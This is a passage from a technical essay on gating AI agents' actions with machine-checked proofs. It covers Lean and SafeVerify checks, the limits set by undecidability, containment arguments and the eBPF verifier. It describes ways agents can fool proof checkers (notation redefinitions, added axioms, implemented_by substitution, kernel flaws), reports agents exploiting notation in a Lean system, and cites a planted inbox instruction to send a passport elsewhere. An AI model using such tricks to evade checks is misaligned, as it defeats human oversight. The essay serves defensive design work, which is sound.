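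The obligation is also the least restrictive safe rule. A rule is safe if every call it accepts is safe in every state the agent cannot rule out. The obligation requires exactly this of each call, so any call that a safe rule accepts also satisfies the obligation. The paper compares this with a fixed cap of 600 euros a night. The cap keeps three nights within 2,000 euros, but it rejects a first night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, even though the total is only 1,900.

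This comparison makes the design look better than it is, because a policy engine that keeps a running total would accept the same three bookings using one addition and one comparison, without a proof. Proofs from the agent become useful when nobody has worked out the exact rule in advance, or when no algorithm can evaluate it. In those cases a fixed rule must refuse some safe calls, but an agent can still make such a call if it finds a proof.

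How often agents will find proofs is an open question. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* comes with definitions and theorems checked in Lean, but it leaves measuring success rates, proof-search times and total costs to later work. A proof that arrives after its *n* control steps have passed is useless, so a slow prover can make a sound gate impractical.

### Whole plans or single steps

A check of the whole plan can cover what the plan achieves as well as what it avoids, for example by requiring that the travel plan include bookings for all three nights. A gate that checks each call separately would accept a first night for 1,900 euros, because that breaks no constraint, even though it leaves only 100 euros for the other two.

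Planted instructions also have less influence on a fixed plan. In the sample session, the agent reads an instruction in a message to send the passport to x@visa.io and tries to follow it. The gate rejects the call because the consulate is the only permitted recipient. But a message that steered the agent towards a worse hotel with a rating of 7 would succeed, since the booking would satisfy every clause. If the agent had completed its plan before opening the inbox, that message would not affect the booking unless the plan used the message to choose the hotel.

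Proving a whole plan safe is limiting because the proof must cover every result the plan's steps might return. An agent that hasn't yet looked up prices can't prove that booking the best hotel each night will cost at most 2,000 euros. It can prove this for a plan that checks the new total before each booking and stops if it would exceed 2,000 euros. Necula and Lee described this technique for their filters, and the check inside the plan does the same job as the gate's check on each call.

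The two approaches differ most when something happens that the plan has no branch for, such as a cancelled room reservation. The agent must then write a new plan and have it verified, whereas an agent that proves single calls can request another room. Proofs about single calls also tend to be short, because each one starts from the present state. A plan with loops is a program, and a proof about it must cover every possible number of repetitions.

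### A design for financial agents

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie and Rashi, 2026) proposes the Lean-Agent Protocol for agents that trade securities. Aristotle, a theorem-proving model from the company Harmonic, translates a firm's written policies into Lean. A policy might forbid trades above 10% of the capital available that day. For each proposed trade, the protocol generates a conjecture that the trade obeys the policies, and allows the trade only if Lean verifies a proof of the conjecture.

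The paper gives a latency of about 5 microseconds per verification. This figure comes from AWS's tests of Cedar, where a model of Cedar written in Lean took that long on average to evaluate one access request. Checking a proof that a trade obeys a policy is a different task, so the figure does not measure the protocol's latency. The claim that the design satisfies the US market-access rule for brokers is based on reasoning about the design, not on an audit.

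The paper also does not measure how often Aristotle mistranslates a policy. Rashie and Rashi leave this to a first deployment phase in "shadow mode", in which staff would compare the system's verdicts with human reviewers'. They also consider the translation the main vulnerability. If planted text leads the model to translate a forbidden action as a permitted one, the kernel will correctly verify a proof of the wrong statement.

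The protocol's description also confuses finding a proof with checking one. It says that Lean's type checker attempts to prove each conjecture submitted to it, but a kernel only checks proofs that something else has found. Lean's automated tactics can find the proof for a simple comparison of two numbers. When they fail, the protocol labels the trade "Refuted". Blocking the trade is the safe choice, but a failed search doesn't establish that the trade breaks a rule.

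### What the checker must fix for itself

An agent can defeat even a flawless checker by giving it a valid proof of an irrelevant statement. The gate must therefore form the statement itself, from the agreed contract and the recorded view. Even then, the agent may be able to change what the statement means. Lean lets users define new notation, so a submission could define the statement's text as shorthand for "true", which is trivial to prove. According to *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, AI agents have already exploited notation changes this way in a system for submitting Lean proofs. The gate can prevent this by building the statement directly in the kernel's internal language, where the agent's notation has no effect.

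The gate must also fix in advance which axioms, or statements accepted without proof, a proof may use. Otherwise an agent could declare the statement it has to prove as an axiom and prove it in one line.

*SafeVerify*, a program for checking untrusted Lean submissions, applies several of these precautions. It takes a target file, which contains the agreed definitions and theorems with gaps, and a submission meant to fill them. It rechecks every declaration in both files with Lean's kernel, in case the submission tampered with Lean's record of what it had checked. It then confirms that each theorem in the submission matches the target, that definitions without gaps are unchanged, and that the proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms. It also rejects definitions marked "partial" or "unsafe", because a function that loops forever can otherwise pass as one that returns the required result.

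By default, the second pass checks only the two files, not the libraries they import. Anyone who lets an agent supply its own library has to extend the check to that library.

Finally, the gate must run exactly the call that the proof is about. If an agent could replace "Aurora, 900 euros" with "Aurora, 9,000 euros" after the check, the proof would still be valid, but it would not cover the call that runs.

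### How far to trust a proof checker

The tricks that *SafeVerify* guards against, such as extra axioms, faulty proof-search tactics and tampering with Lean's records, all exploit software around the kernel, which is some evidence that the kernel itself is harder to exploit. But a flaw in the kernel would do the most damage. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an agent that got the kernel to accept one could prove every obligation, and the gate would accept every call. An agent that can find difficult proofs may also be good at finding such a flaw.

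A small checker is easier to reimplement. Necula and Lee argued that their checking algorithm was so simple that anyone who distrusted their implementation could write another. Since version 4.35, Lean can run several bundled checkers on the same proof. If the gate requires all of them to accept the same statement, one sound checker is enough to stop a false proof. Using different proof assistants, such as Lean and Rocq, is harder because somebody has to translate the obligation from one language to the other and justify that the two versions mean the same thing.

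A checker can also be proved correct. The MetaRocq project has written a checker for the core logic of Rocq and proved in Rocq that the checker is correct. The proof assumes that computations in that logic always finish. Some assumption of this kind has to remain, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

Extra kernels offer no protection if the machine runs something other than what the proof describes. Lean has a keyword, "implemented_by", that makes the compiler replace a function with different code. The proof is about the original function, so every kernel will correctly accept it. *SafeVerify* does not detect the substitution and leaves users to search the source text for such keywords. This matters a great deal when the agent supplies a program, but hardly at all for a hotel booking, where the agent supplies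 only a name, a night and an amount.

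## When the action is a program: what undecidability rules out

A gate that must approve a script before it starts has to judge every way the script could run. How hard this is depends on which of several separate limits the script obeys.

Loops and recursion are the most familiar sources of unbounded behavior. Necula and Lee's packet filters could only jump forward, so each instruction ran at most once, and a filter of 28 instructions finished within 28 steps. A program with a loop or a function that calls itself can run for far more steps than it has instructions, and the number of repetitions may depend on data that isn't known when the program is checked.

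Even a program that always finishes can have unbounded input. For any program P, we can write another that reads a whole number *n*, runs P for *n* steps, and deletes a file if P has finished by then. The new program finishes for every *n*. But it deletes the file for some *n* if and only if P eventually finishes, so a gate that must cover all inputs has to determine whether P ever finishes.

If a program can keep requesting memory, it may never return to an earlier state, so a gate can't recognise an endless run by waiting for a state to repeat. A limit on running time matters most, because it also limits how much input the program can read and how much memory it can fill. A program that must stop after 100 steps can read at most 100 symbols of input and fill at most 100 memory cells.

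Finally, a program may load or rewrite code while it runs. This does not expand what programs can compute, since any general-purpose language can already express an interpreter for all other programs, but it means the gate lacks some of the code it would need to analyze. For example, if a script downloads a second script and executes it, the gate cannot inspect the second one in advance.

### Why no gate is right about every program

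The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case.

Suppose an algorithm H could always determine whether a given program finishes on a given input. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program X and uses H to check whether X finishes when its input is its own text. D loops forever if H returns "yes" and stops if H returns "no". When D runs on its own text, H checks whether D itself finishes, and D then does the opposite of what H returned. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

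Suppose that no script may delete a certain file. A perfect gate would always answer, refuse every script that would delete the file, and accept every other script. Such a gate could be used to solve the halting problem.

1. Take any program P, together with its input.
2. Write the script Q: "run P, then delete the file". Q runs P in an interpreter that only imitates file operations, so P itself cannot touch the real file.
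3. Q deletes the file exactly when P finishes, because otherwise Q never reaches its last line.
4. Submit Q to the gate without running it. If the gate refuses Q, then P finishes. If the gate accepts Q, then P runs forever.

This would settle the halting problem for every program P, so no such gate exists. A gate that has to be secure can give up only completeness, so it refuses an action if it finds no proof within a set time.

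If Q would delete the file, the gate can eventually discover this by running Q on a copy of the system. But if Q would never delete it, running the copy longer can't prove that, because P might still finish at the next step. This problem arises even when P is only a few lines of code. For example, P could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop on finding one. A gate that correctly decided whether "run P, then delete the file" would ever delete the file would have settled Goldbach's conjecture.

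### Rice's theorem and its scope

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to nearly every question about what programs compute. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on which inputs the program finishes on and what it outputs for them. The property is trivial if all programs have it or none do. Rice's theorem is that, for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

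The proof resembles the one for the file. Suppose that a program that never finishes on any input lacks the property, and let G be a program that has it. (If the program that never finishes has the property, the same argument works with a G that lacks it.) Given any P and its input, we can write a program that first runs P on that input, discards the result, and then behaves like G. If P finishes, the new program computes the same function as G, so it has the property. Otherwise it never finishes on any input, so it lacks the property. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

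Melo, Máximo and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). If a program's actions count as its output, "never takes an action outside the allowed set" is a semantic property. Some programs have it and some lack it, so no algorithm can decide it for all programs.

Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than 100 lines, or about its running time, because two programs can compute the same function at different speeds. It also concerns only algorithms that must handle every program, so a proof may be easy to find for a particular program or a restricted class of programs.

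### Blocking an effect without predicting it

A gate at the file system can protect the file from Q by refusing any deletion when a program requests it. If P finishes, Q requests the deletion and the gate blocks it. If P runs forever, Q never makes the request. The file survives in both cases, so the gate doesn't have to determine whether P finishes. A gate that must approve Q before it starts does have to determine this.

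Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider make this distinction exact in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006). They model an untrusted program as a Turing machine (a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory) that also records its security-relevant events. A static check accepts or rejects the program before it runs. A monitor watches the events and intervenes when the next one would break the policy. A rewriter changes the program before it runs so that it cannot break the policy. If the original program already obeyed the policy, the rewritten one must behave equivalently.

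| Policy | Static check | Monitor | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program stops within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The program never writes to the disk's boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| The program behaves as if a secret file did not exist | No | No | Yes |
| The program finishes on at least one input | No | No | No |

Static checks can enforce exactly the decidable policies. To check the 100-step rule, a verifier only needs to simulate the program for 100 steps on every possible input of 100 symbols. The boot-sector rule is undecidable for the same reason as the file rule, but a monitor can enforce it by checking each step before it runs.

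All policies that a monitor can enforce belong to a class called coRE. If a program can break such a policy, a search through longer and longer runs will eventually find a violation. If the program can't break the policy, the search may go on forever. A monitor doesn't need that search to end, because it only has to detect a violation that is about to happen.

A monitor cannot enforce every policy in coRE. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. When a program announces that it will no longer use the resource, the service lends it to another. The policy requires these announcements to be true. A monitor can detect a program that uses the resource after giving it up, but by then two programs are using it at once. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine, when the program makes the announcement, whether it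 will ever use the resource again, which amounts to solving the halting problem. A gate on single effects therefore avoids prediction only if it can still stop the harmful effect when the program attempts it.

The secret-file policy concerns what the program would have done if the file had been absent, so a monitor cannot enforce it. A rewriter can enforce the policy by changing every request for a directory listing so that the result omits the file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it, so the rewriter never has to determine which kind of program it was given.

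Approval in advance still has advantages. Hamlen and colleagues point out that a monitor may detect a violation late in a run and have to undo half-finished work, whereas a static check rejects the program before it runs. An agent may also ask to install software on a machine with no gate, such as a customer's phone, where a harmful program can be stopped only before it is installed.

Proof-carrying code makes such approval possible by having the supplier attach a proof that the program obeys the boot-sector rule. The gate can always decide whether the proof establishes this, even though no algorithm can decide for every program whether it obeys the rule. The halting problem now limits which programs the supplier can find proofs for.

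### The argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the halting problem to argue that no control method can safely contain an AI far more intelligent than any human.

1. A superintelligent machine runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the result.
2. To contain it, a control strategy must stop it from acting when there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm humans, and must let it act otherwise.
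3. The strategy therefore needs a function Harm(R, D) that always returns the correct answer.
4. No such function exists. If it did, one could apply it to a program that runs any Turing machine T on an input I and then calls HarmHumans, an operation that harms people. This program does harm exactly when T finishes on I, so the function would solve the halting problem.
5. A superintelligence can simulate every Turing machine, its input may describe any of them, and its language contains at least one operation like HarmHumans. Restricting attention to superintelligent machines therefore does not make the problem easier.

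The fourth step is sound and uses the same reduction as "run P, then delete the file". The weak point is the definition of containment, which requires the strategy to let the machine act whenever no harm would follow. A gate that refuses everything it cannot prove harmless fails this definition, even though it lets no harm through. Alfonseca and colleagues allow that approximate methods might work, with a small but nonzero error rate. A gate that refuses by default can limit its errors to refusing harmless actions.

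The third step also assumes that the strategy has to predict harm. In their model, a monitor could instead refuse the operation HarmHumans whenever the program reached it. Real harms do not come as a single labelled operation, so somebody has to specify which actions count as harmful. That may be the harder problem, but it is separate from the halting problem.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, objects that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers care about particular ones. It compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Designers can write programs that are easy to verify, and can build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. Melo and colleagues likewise recommend building systems from components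 with proven properties instead of verifying an arbitrary finished system. They regard their undecidability result as support for Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this, arguing that verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change can't operate under such restrictions. Their argument has some force against CSER's suggestion about subroutines, because coding agents constantly write and run new programs. But a gate can restrict the programs a machine submits without restricting how it reasons. For example, an AI could use any method to search for a shorter delivery route, as long as the program it submitted for controlling the lorries came with a proof that they would never exceed the speed limit.

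The theorem therefore rules out a containment method that is exact for all programs, but not a sound method that refuses many harmless programs. Neither CSER nor Melo and colleagues show that the programs such a method accepts would be useful enough, and computability theory can't settle that question.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues more broadly, from the results of Gödel and Turing, that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. Even if that is right, a gate that checks individual effects does not depend on predicting the AI's behavior.

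### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether a safety certificate can survive when a system modifies itself. A computable rule Φ turns each version of the system into the next, and a version and its successor agree in safety if both are safe or both are unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide this agreement for every program if Φ meets three conditions: its effect depends only on what the program computes, it turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and it leaves unsafe a program that never finishes on any input. Agreement in safety is then a non-trivial semantic property, so Rice's theorem applies.

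The theorem covers all programs, including those whose present safety is unknown. Knowing that the current version of a system is safe can make it much easier to decide whether the next version will be. The theorem therefore does not support Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that nobody can decide whether a system known to be safe will still be safe after its next change, and hence that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

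In the paper's example of this gap, a program is "safe" if it finishes on every input, and Φ changes a program so that it runs forever on every input except possibly 0. Φ therefore makes every safe program unsafe. If the current version is known to be safe, a trivial algorithm can correctly decide whether the next version is safe by always answering "no".

For other rules, if a safe program may write the complete code of its successor, the successor can be any program, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether it is safe. A gate can handle this by requiring a proof of safety for each new version before it runs. The system can then keep changing, and every version that runs is safe, but the gate will refuse some safe versions and the system has to wait for each verdict.

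Gumbau Mezquita accepts that such restrictions work but regards them as sacrificing generality. The theorem doesn't apply if Φ may use only a suitably restricted set of changes. With proof-carrying code, the system stops between changes and loses safe actions whose proofs are too complex, but it can still keep changing. A gate outside the agent may not need a new proof for each version. Moon and Varshney's theorem covers every action the AI could choose, so it still holds after the AI has rewritten itself, provided that the AI can't rewrite the gate.

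The paper also argues that supervision by other AIs leads to an endless regress, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI that needs auditing. This argument does not apply to a proof checker, which is a small, fixed program and does not have to find the proofs it checks.

Another of the paper's theorems is a good argument for proofs over tests. It concerns verifiers that test a system on finitely many inputs and approve it if it behaves correctly on all of them. If the inputs are predictable, some program behaves correctly on exactly those inputs and wrongly on all others, and the verifier approves it. Adding inputs at each stage would expose that program, but a self-rewriting system can switch to a new program fitted to the new inputs. The verifier then approves every version, although none is safe. A proof checker does not have this weakness, because a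 proof about a program's text can cover infinitely many inputs.

### Safe programs that have no proof

A gate that accepts only programs proved safe will refuse some safe ones because nobody finds a proof in time, and others because no proof exists.

If Lean proves only true statements, then some safe scripts have no proof of safety in Lean. Suppose instead that whenever a script of the form "run P, then delete the file" never deletes the file, Lean has a proof that it doesn't. A computer could then solve the halting problem by running P while also going through all possible texts in order of length, checking whether each is a valid proof that the script never deletes the file. Either P would finish, or the search would eventually find a proof, which would show that P never finishes. But Turing showed that no algorithm can determine whether P finishes for every P, so the supposition is false.

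The same reasoning applies to every proof system with a mechanical checker. Adding an axiom can make more scripts provable, but some will always remain unprovable. This is a form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, construct a harmless program that a given verifier can never approve. In the simplest version, the program runs the verifier on its own code to check whether it always finishes. It then loops forever if the verifier returns "well-behaved" and stops at once otherwise. A verifier that is never wrong therefore can't return "well-behaved", so the program stops and is in fact well-behaved. This version works only if the verifier always returns an answer. The full construction doesn't need that assumption, because the program takes a record of the verifier's run as input and never has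 to wait for the verifier to finish.

Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that an AI system that is never wrong, and that people trust never to be wrong, cannot match humans on every task. Their reason is that humans can prove that a program written only to contradict the verifier's approval finishes, while the verifier cannot approve it. But the human proof assumes that the verifier is never wrong. A second verifier with that assumption as an axiom could approve the program too, although it could not approve a similar program written to contradict its own approval. For a gate the loss is negligible, because nobody needs such programs.

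Programs can also be hard to judge even when nobody designed them to be. The busy beaver problem is to find how long a Turing machine with a given number of states can run on a blank tape before it stops. A machine with five states and two symbols has only ten rules, yet when Alfonseca and colleagues wrote their paper, about 40 such machines seemed to run forever and nobody had proved it. An online collaboration settled the last of them in 2024 and checked the result in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. No general method can do this for every number of states, and some of the machines needed individual proofs.

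A gate can refuse any program whose safety it can't decide. An agent whose task depends on running programs then has a reason to write ones it can prove safe.

### The reply that real machines are finite

Turing's proof requires unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with *M* bits of memory has 2ᴹ possible states. If it receives no input during a run, each state determines the next, so once it returns to an earlier state, it will repeat forever. It must therefore stop or begin to repeat within 2ᴹ steps, and an algorithm can determine which.

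Melo and colleagues object that checking a computer in this way would take a much larger computer. But a single run without further input can be checked with little more than twice the memory, by running two copies of the program, one at twice the speed of the other. If the program is looping, the faster copy will eventually be in the same state as the slower one.

The obstacle is time. One kilobyte is 8,192 bits, so it has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, suggests a tractable limit of about 2⁸⁰ states, while one megabit has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Even 2⁸⁰ steps would take about 38 years on a million processors, each running a billion steps per second.

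Better algorithms help with many finite systems, but not all. Gumbau Mezquita points out that checking a fixed finite system is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, so unless P = PSPACE, no method can check all such systems in polynomial time.

Undecidability also returns if a guarantee has to hold for every amount of memory. If P finishes, it finishes on some machine with enough memory, so a gate that guaranteed "this script never deletes the file, however much memory the machine has" would again have to solve the halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita bases a similar argument on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. Someone who runs one machine with fixed memory doesn't need such a guarantee, but a company that sells software for all kinds of computers might.

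Melo and colleagues propose to restore decidability by building AI systems that always halt. A single pass through a neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of operations. An agent that keeps calling the network in a loop may not, so they suggest a global counter that ends the run after a set number of steps. They claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable, but this is true only if the input is also bounded. The program that reads *n* and runs P for *n* steps always halts, yet no algorithm can decide for every P whether some *n* makes it delete the file. If the input has exactly *L* bits, a checker can try all 2ᴸ inputs, but for a prompt of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each, that is 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ cases.

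Finiteness makes the question decidable, but it doesn't make trying every case practical. A proof can avoid checking each case. The proof for the 500-dollar spending limit takes a few lines and covers every whole number because it relies on a statement that remains true after each payment. Whether a larger program has such a short proof depends much more on how it is written than on how much memory it uses.

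## Making programs checkable: invariants, bounds and restricted languages

A gate that checks programs can avoid the halting problem in four ways. It can require a proof based on loop invariants, which somebody has to find. It can check a fixed number of passes through each loop, which leaves longer runs unchecked. It can accept only programs written in a restricted language, which excludes many useful ones. Or it can let the program run but stop it at a limit, perhaps partway through its task.

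### One proof for any number of passes

Suppose an agent submits a script that pays a list of *n* invoices, each for a whole number of dollars from 1 to 50. The script may pay out at most 500 dollars in total, and the list can have any length. The variable *s* holds the total paid so far, and *r* holds what remains of the budget:

```
s := 0;  r := 500;  i := 0
while i < n:
    if a[i] ≤ r:
        pay a[i]
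        s := s + a[i]
        r := r − a[i]
    i := i + 1
```

The gate has to establish that *s* never exceeds 500. Sample lists can't settle this, because there are infinitely many lists. The invariant "*s* + *r* = 500 and *r* ≥ 0" can, if three things are true:

1. The invariant holds when the loop starts. At that point *s* is 0 and *r* is 500.
2. Every pass preserves it. If the invoice is larger than *r*, the script leaves *s* and *r* alone. Otherwise the new values add up to (*s* + *a*[*i*]) + (*r* − *a*[*i*]) = *s* + *r* = 500, and *r* − *a*[*i*] isn't negative because the script has just tested that *a*[*i*] ≤ *r*.
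3. The invariant implies the specification. If *s* + *r* = 500 and *r* ≥ 0, then *s* ≤ 500.

This argument holds for any *n* and any number of earlier passes, so the same few lines cover a list of three invoices or three million. An SMT solver can check all three conditions automatically because they involve only sums and comparisons of whole numbers.

Finding the invariant is the hard part. The specification itself, *s* ≤ 500, doesn't work because it fails the second condition, which has to hold in every state a candidate invariant allows, including states the script never reaches. For example, *s* ≤ 500 allows the state *s* = 480 and *r* = 300, in which an invoice for 50 dollars passes the test and raises *s* to 530. The equation *s* + *r* = 500 excludes this state, but somebody has to think of it, and *r* doesn't appear in the specification.

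Since some safe programs have no proof of safety at all, no algorithm can produce a checkable invariant for every safe program.

Even a very short program may need an added invariant before a verifier can prove it correct. The Dafny project gives the example of a loop that computes a whole-number square root of *N* by counting *q* up from 0 as long as (*q* + 1)² ≤ *N*. Dafny can't prove that the result satisfies *q*² ≤ *N* < (*q* + 1)² until the programmer adds *q*² ≤ *N* as an invariant. The project's tool dafny-annotator uses a language model to guess such lines and keeps the guesses that Dafny can prove.

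Of 326 small test programs, 243 needed no added lines. On the other 83, Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model far less capable than current models, succeeded 15.7% of the time as released and 50.6% after training on examples.

### Proving that a loop ends

The invariant does not guarantee that the script finishes. Suppose the programmer indents the last line too far, so that *i* increases only after a payment. When an invoice exceeds *r*, the script tests it forever. The total still stays within 500 dollars, but the suppliers further down the list never get paid.

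A termination measure rules this out. It is a whole number that cannot go below 0 and falls on every pass, so the loop must end. In the correct script, *n* − *i* is a termination measure, because it starts at *n* and falls by 1 on each pass. In the faulty version it stays the same whenever the script skips an invoice, so the proof fails.

For nested loops, a pair of numbers can be used to show that the program terminates. If the script may retry a failed payment three times, the pair is the number of invoices left and the number of retries left. Each step must lower the first number, or keep it the same and lower the second. The script can reset the retries to three when it moves to the next invoice, because the number of invoices left has gone down.

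A measure proves that a loop ends, but not that it ends soon. A loop that counts down from 2⁶⁴ has a valid measure, but at a billion passes per second it takes about 585 years to finish.

### Checking a fixed number of passes

Bounded model checking needs no invariant. A tool copies the loop body *k* times and builds a formula that is true if some input breaks the specification within those *k* passes. An SMT solver then looks for such an input.

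Suppose the programmer forgot the test *a*[*i*] ≤ *r*, so the script pays every invoice. The solver looks for up to *k* invoices of 1 to 50 dollars that total more than 500 dollars. For *k* = 10 there are none, since ten invoices total at most 500 dollars. For *k* = 11 it returns eleven invoices of 50 dollars, which total 550. A gate that unrolled the loop only ten times would accept this script, which could then break the limit on the eleventh pass.

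Trying to prove the invariant would expose the mistake without unrolling the loop. If *r* is 20 and the script pays 50 dollars regardless, *r* becomes −30, so the pass does not preserve the invariant. But a failed proof can also mean that the candidate invariant was too weak, as *s* ≤ 500 was for the correct script. A counterexample from bounded model checking, by contrast, is a complete run from the start, which a programmer can replay. This makes the method very good for finding faults, but a gate has to establish that there are none.

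A bounded result holds for every run if no run can make more than *k* passes through the loop. The tool can test this by having the solver search for an input that leads to pass *k* + 1. If the mailbox never holds more than 20 invoices, no such input exists for *k* = 20, and 20 copies of the loop cover every case. Some tools instead use *k*-induction, which checks that the first *k* passes are safe and that any *k* safe passes in a row are followed by another safe one. With *k* = 1, this is the ordinary invariant argument.

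Every extra pass through a loop makes the formula longer, and the solver's running time can grow much faster than the formula's length. Solvers therefore usually can't check loops over millions of records.

### The eBPF verifier

For more than a decade, Linux has had a gate that inspects programs before they run. Its eBPF system lets users load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic or record what other software does. eBPF grew out of the packet filters that Necula and Lee used in their experiments. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) explains that a part of the kernel called the verifier checks that each program uses memory safely and finishes on all inputs. The program's supplier normally provides no proof.

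The verifier simulates the program one instruction at a time along each path. For each register (a slot that holds one number or address), it records the kind of value, the smallest and largest values possible, and any bits whose value is certain. In an example from the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, a program reads one byte, which must be between 0 and 255, and multiplies it by 14. The result is at most 3,570, and its last bit is 0 because 14 is even.

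Tests in the program narrow these ranges. If a program tests whether a value is greater than 8, the verifier takes the value's minimum to be 9 on the branch where the test succeeds and its maximum to be 8 on the other. The verifier rejects a program that reads bytes 12 and 13 of a network packet without first testing that the packet has at least 14 bytes.

When the facts recorded for a path contradict each other, as when a value must be even but the only number in its range is 3, the path can never run. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) addresses how the verifier can recognize such paths.

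To save time, the verifier skips the rest of a path if it has already accepted the same code from a more general state. For example, if the remaining instructions are safe for every value from 0 to 100, they are safe for values from 10 to 20.

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*, a program from an unprivileged user can have at most 4,096 instructions, every program gets at most 512 bytes of stack memory, and the verifier gives up after simulating 1 million instructions. Starovoitov (2019), an eBPF developer, raised the verifier's limit from about 130,000 instructions and put the worst-case verification time at a tenth of a second.

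The one-million limit applies to simulated instructions, so a short program with a long loop can exceed it. According to a comment in the Linux kernel's code for bounded loops, the verifier may also fail to detect some infinite loops. In either case, the limit ends the analysis and the kernel refuses the program. The verifier therefore always halts, but the kernel refuses some programs that would have finished.

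Linux has gradually allowed more kinds of loop, as eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF* describes:

| Kernel version | What programs may use | How the verifier handles the passes |
|---|---|---|
| Before 5.3 | No loops; the compiler writes out each pass | Checks every copy as ordinary code |
| 5.3 | Loops with a bound the verifier can establish | Simulates one pass after another |
| 5.17 | A kernel function that repeats a piece of code up to about 8 million times | Does not simulate each pass; the kernel function guarantees the end |
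| 6.4 | Iterators, which supply one element per pass | Checks two cases, "no more elements" and "another element" |

Simulating a loop one pass at a time is bounded model checking, except that the verifier rejects any program it can't finish checking. If a loop runs once for each byte of a packet, and the packet's length can be any 16-bit number, the verifier has to follow up to 65,535 passes and may reach its instruction limit first. Programmers often avoid this by scanning only the first 100 bytes.

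With an iterator, the verifier can stop simulating the loop when it returns to the top in a state that an earlier one covers, because further passes can't lead to anything new. The earlier state is an invariant, which the verifier has found without help. The invariant doesn't prove that the loop ends. A kernel developer writing as ecree (2019) objected that a paper on another verifier, PREVAIL, didn't explain how to prove this. For iterators, the kernel's code guarantees that the loop ends, because it must eventually report that no elements are left.

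*SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (Zingerman, 2026) describes a way to find such invariants for ordinary loops. For a loop that counts *i* from 0 up to 1,000, an extra analysis works out in advance that *i* grows by 1 per pass. The verifier then enters the loop with the whole range 0 to 999, finds that the next pass adds nothing new, and finishes after two visits instead of 1,000. The analysis also computes how many passes are possible, which serves as a termination measure.

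Zingerman tested a prototype on 6,705 programs, of which 382 had required more than 10,000 simulated instructions. The prototype cut that number by more than half for 89 of the 382, but it rejected 38 programs that the existing verifier accepted. One difficulty is that a loop may irregularly change a register other than its counter. If the verifier widens only the counter, the loop appears able to exit on any pass, and the verifier has to explore a separate exit for each value of the other register. By late November 2026, the Linux kernel's BPF development tree contained a loop analysis of this kind.

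### Safe programs the verifier refuses

The verifier records a range for each register separately, so it usually loses relations between registers. Cai and colleagues give the example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes *u* bytes, where *u* is between 0 and 800. The second starts at position *u* and may take at most 800 − *u* bytes, so it always stays within the buffer.

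The verifier gives both the starting position and the length a range of 0 to 800. Adding the two gives a possible end at byte 1,600, so the verifier rejects the program. The ranges don't record that the two numbers add up to 800, just as the candidate *s* ≤ 500 left out that *s* + *r* = 500.

Tracking such relations inside the kernel would take too much code and time, according to Cai and colleagues. Two recent projects, the eBPF Certificate Framework and Proof-Carrying BPF, instead let the supplier provide a proof when the verifier can't establish that a program is safe. Necula and Lee proposed proofs for the same kind of code 30 years earlier. The kernel generates a statement of the possible violation. For the buffer program, it is that 0 ≤ *u* ≤ 800 and *u* + (800 − *u*) > 800. A solver outside the kernel proves that this is impossible, and a checker inside the kernel checks the proof,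 which in this case has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Thousands of safe programs that the verifier used to reject can now run this way.

An agent that writes its own programs can use a refusal only if it can tell what to change. The verifier's message marks where the analysis stopped. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) points out that this can be far from where the program lost a fact it needed to pass verification. *BPF in the agentic era* (Alden, 2026) reports that, in Starovoitov's experience, BPF is the only kind of code for which language models give up instead of producing something.

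### Errors in the verifier itself

A program the verifier accepts runs inside the kernel with few further checks. If the verifier computes too narrow a range, it may accept a program that reads or overwrites the kernel's memory. Researchers have repeatedly found mistakes in the range calculations, and developers are still fixing other parts of the verifier. One September fix (Linux kernel, 2026), for an error Nicholas Carlini reported, makes the verifier reject programs in which the same instruction receives a special kind of pointer on some paths but not others.

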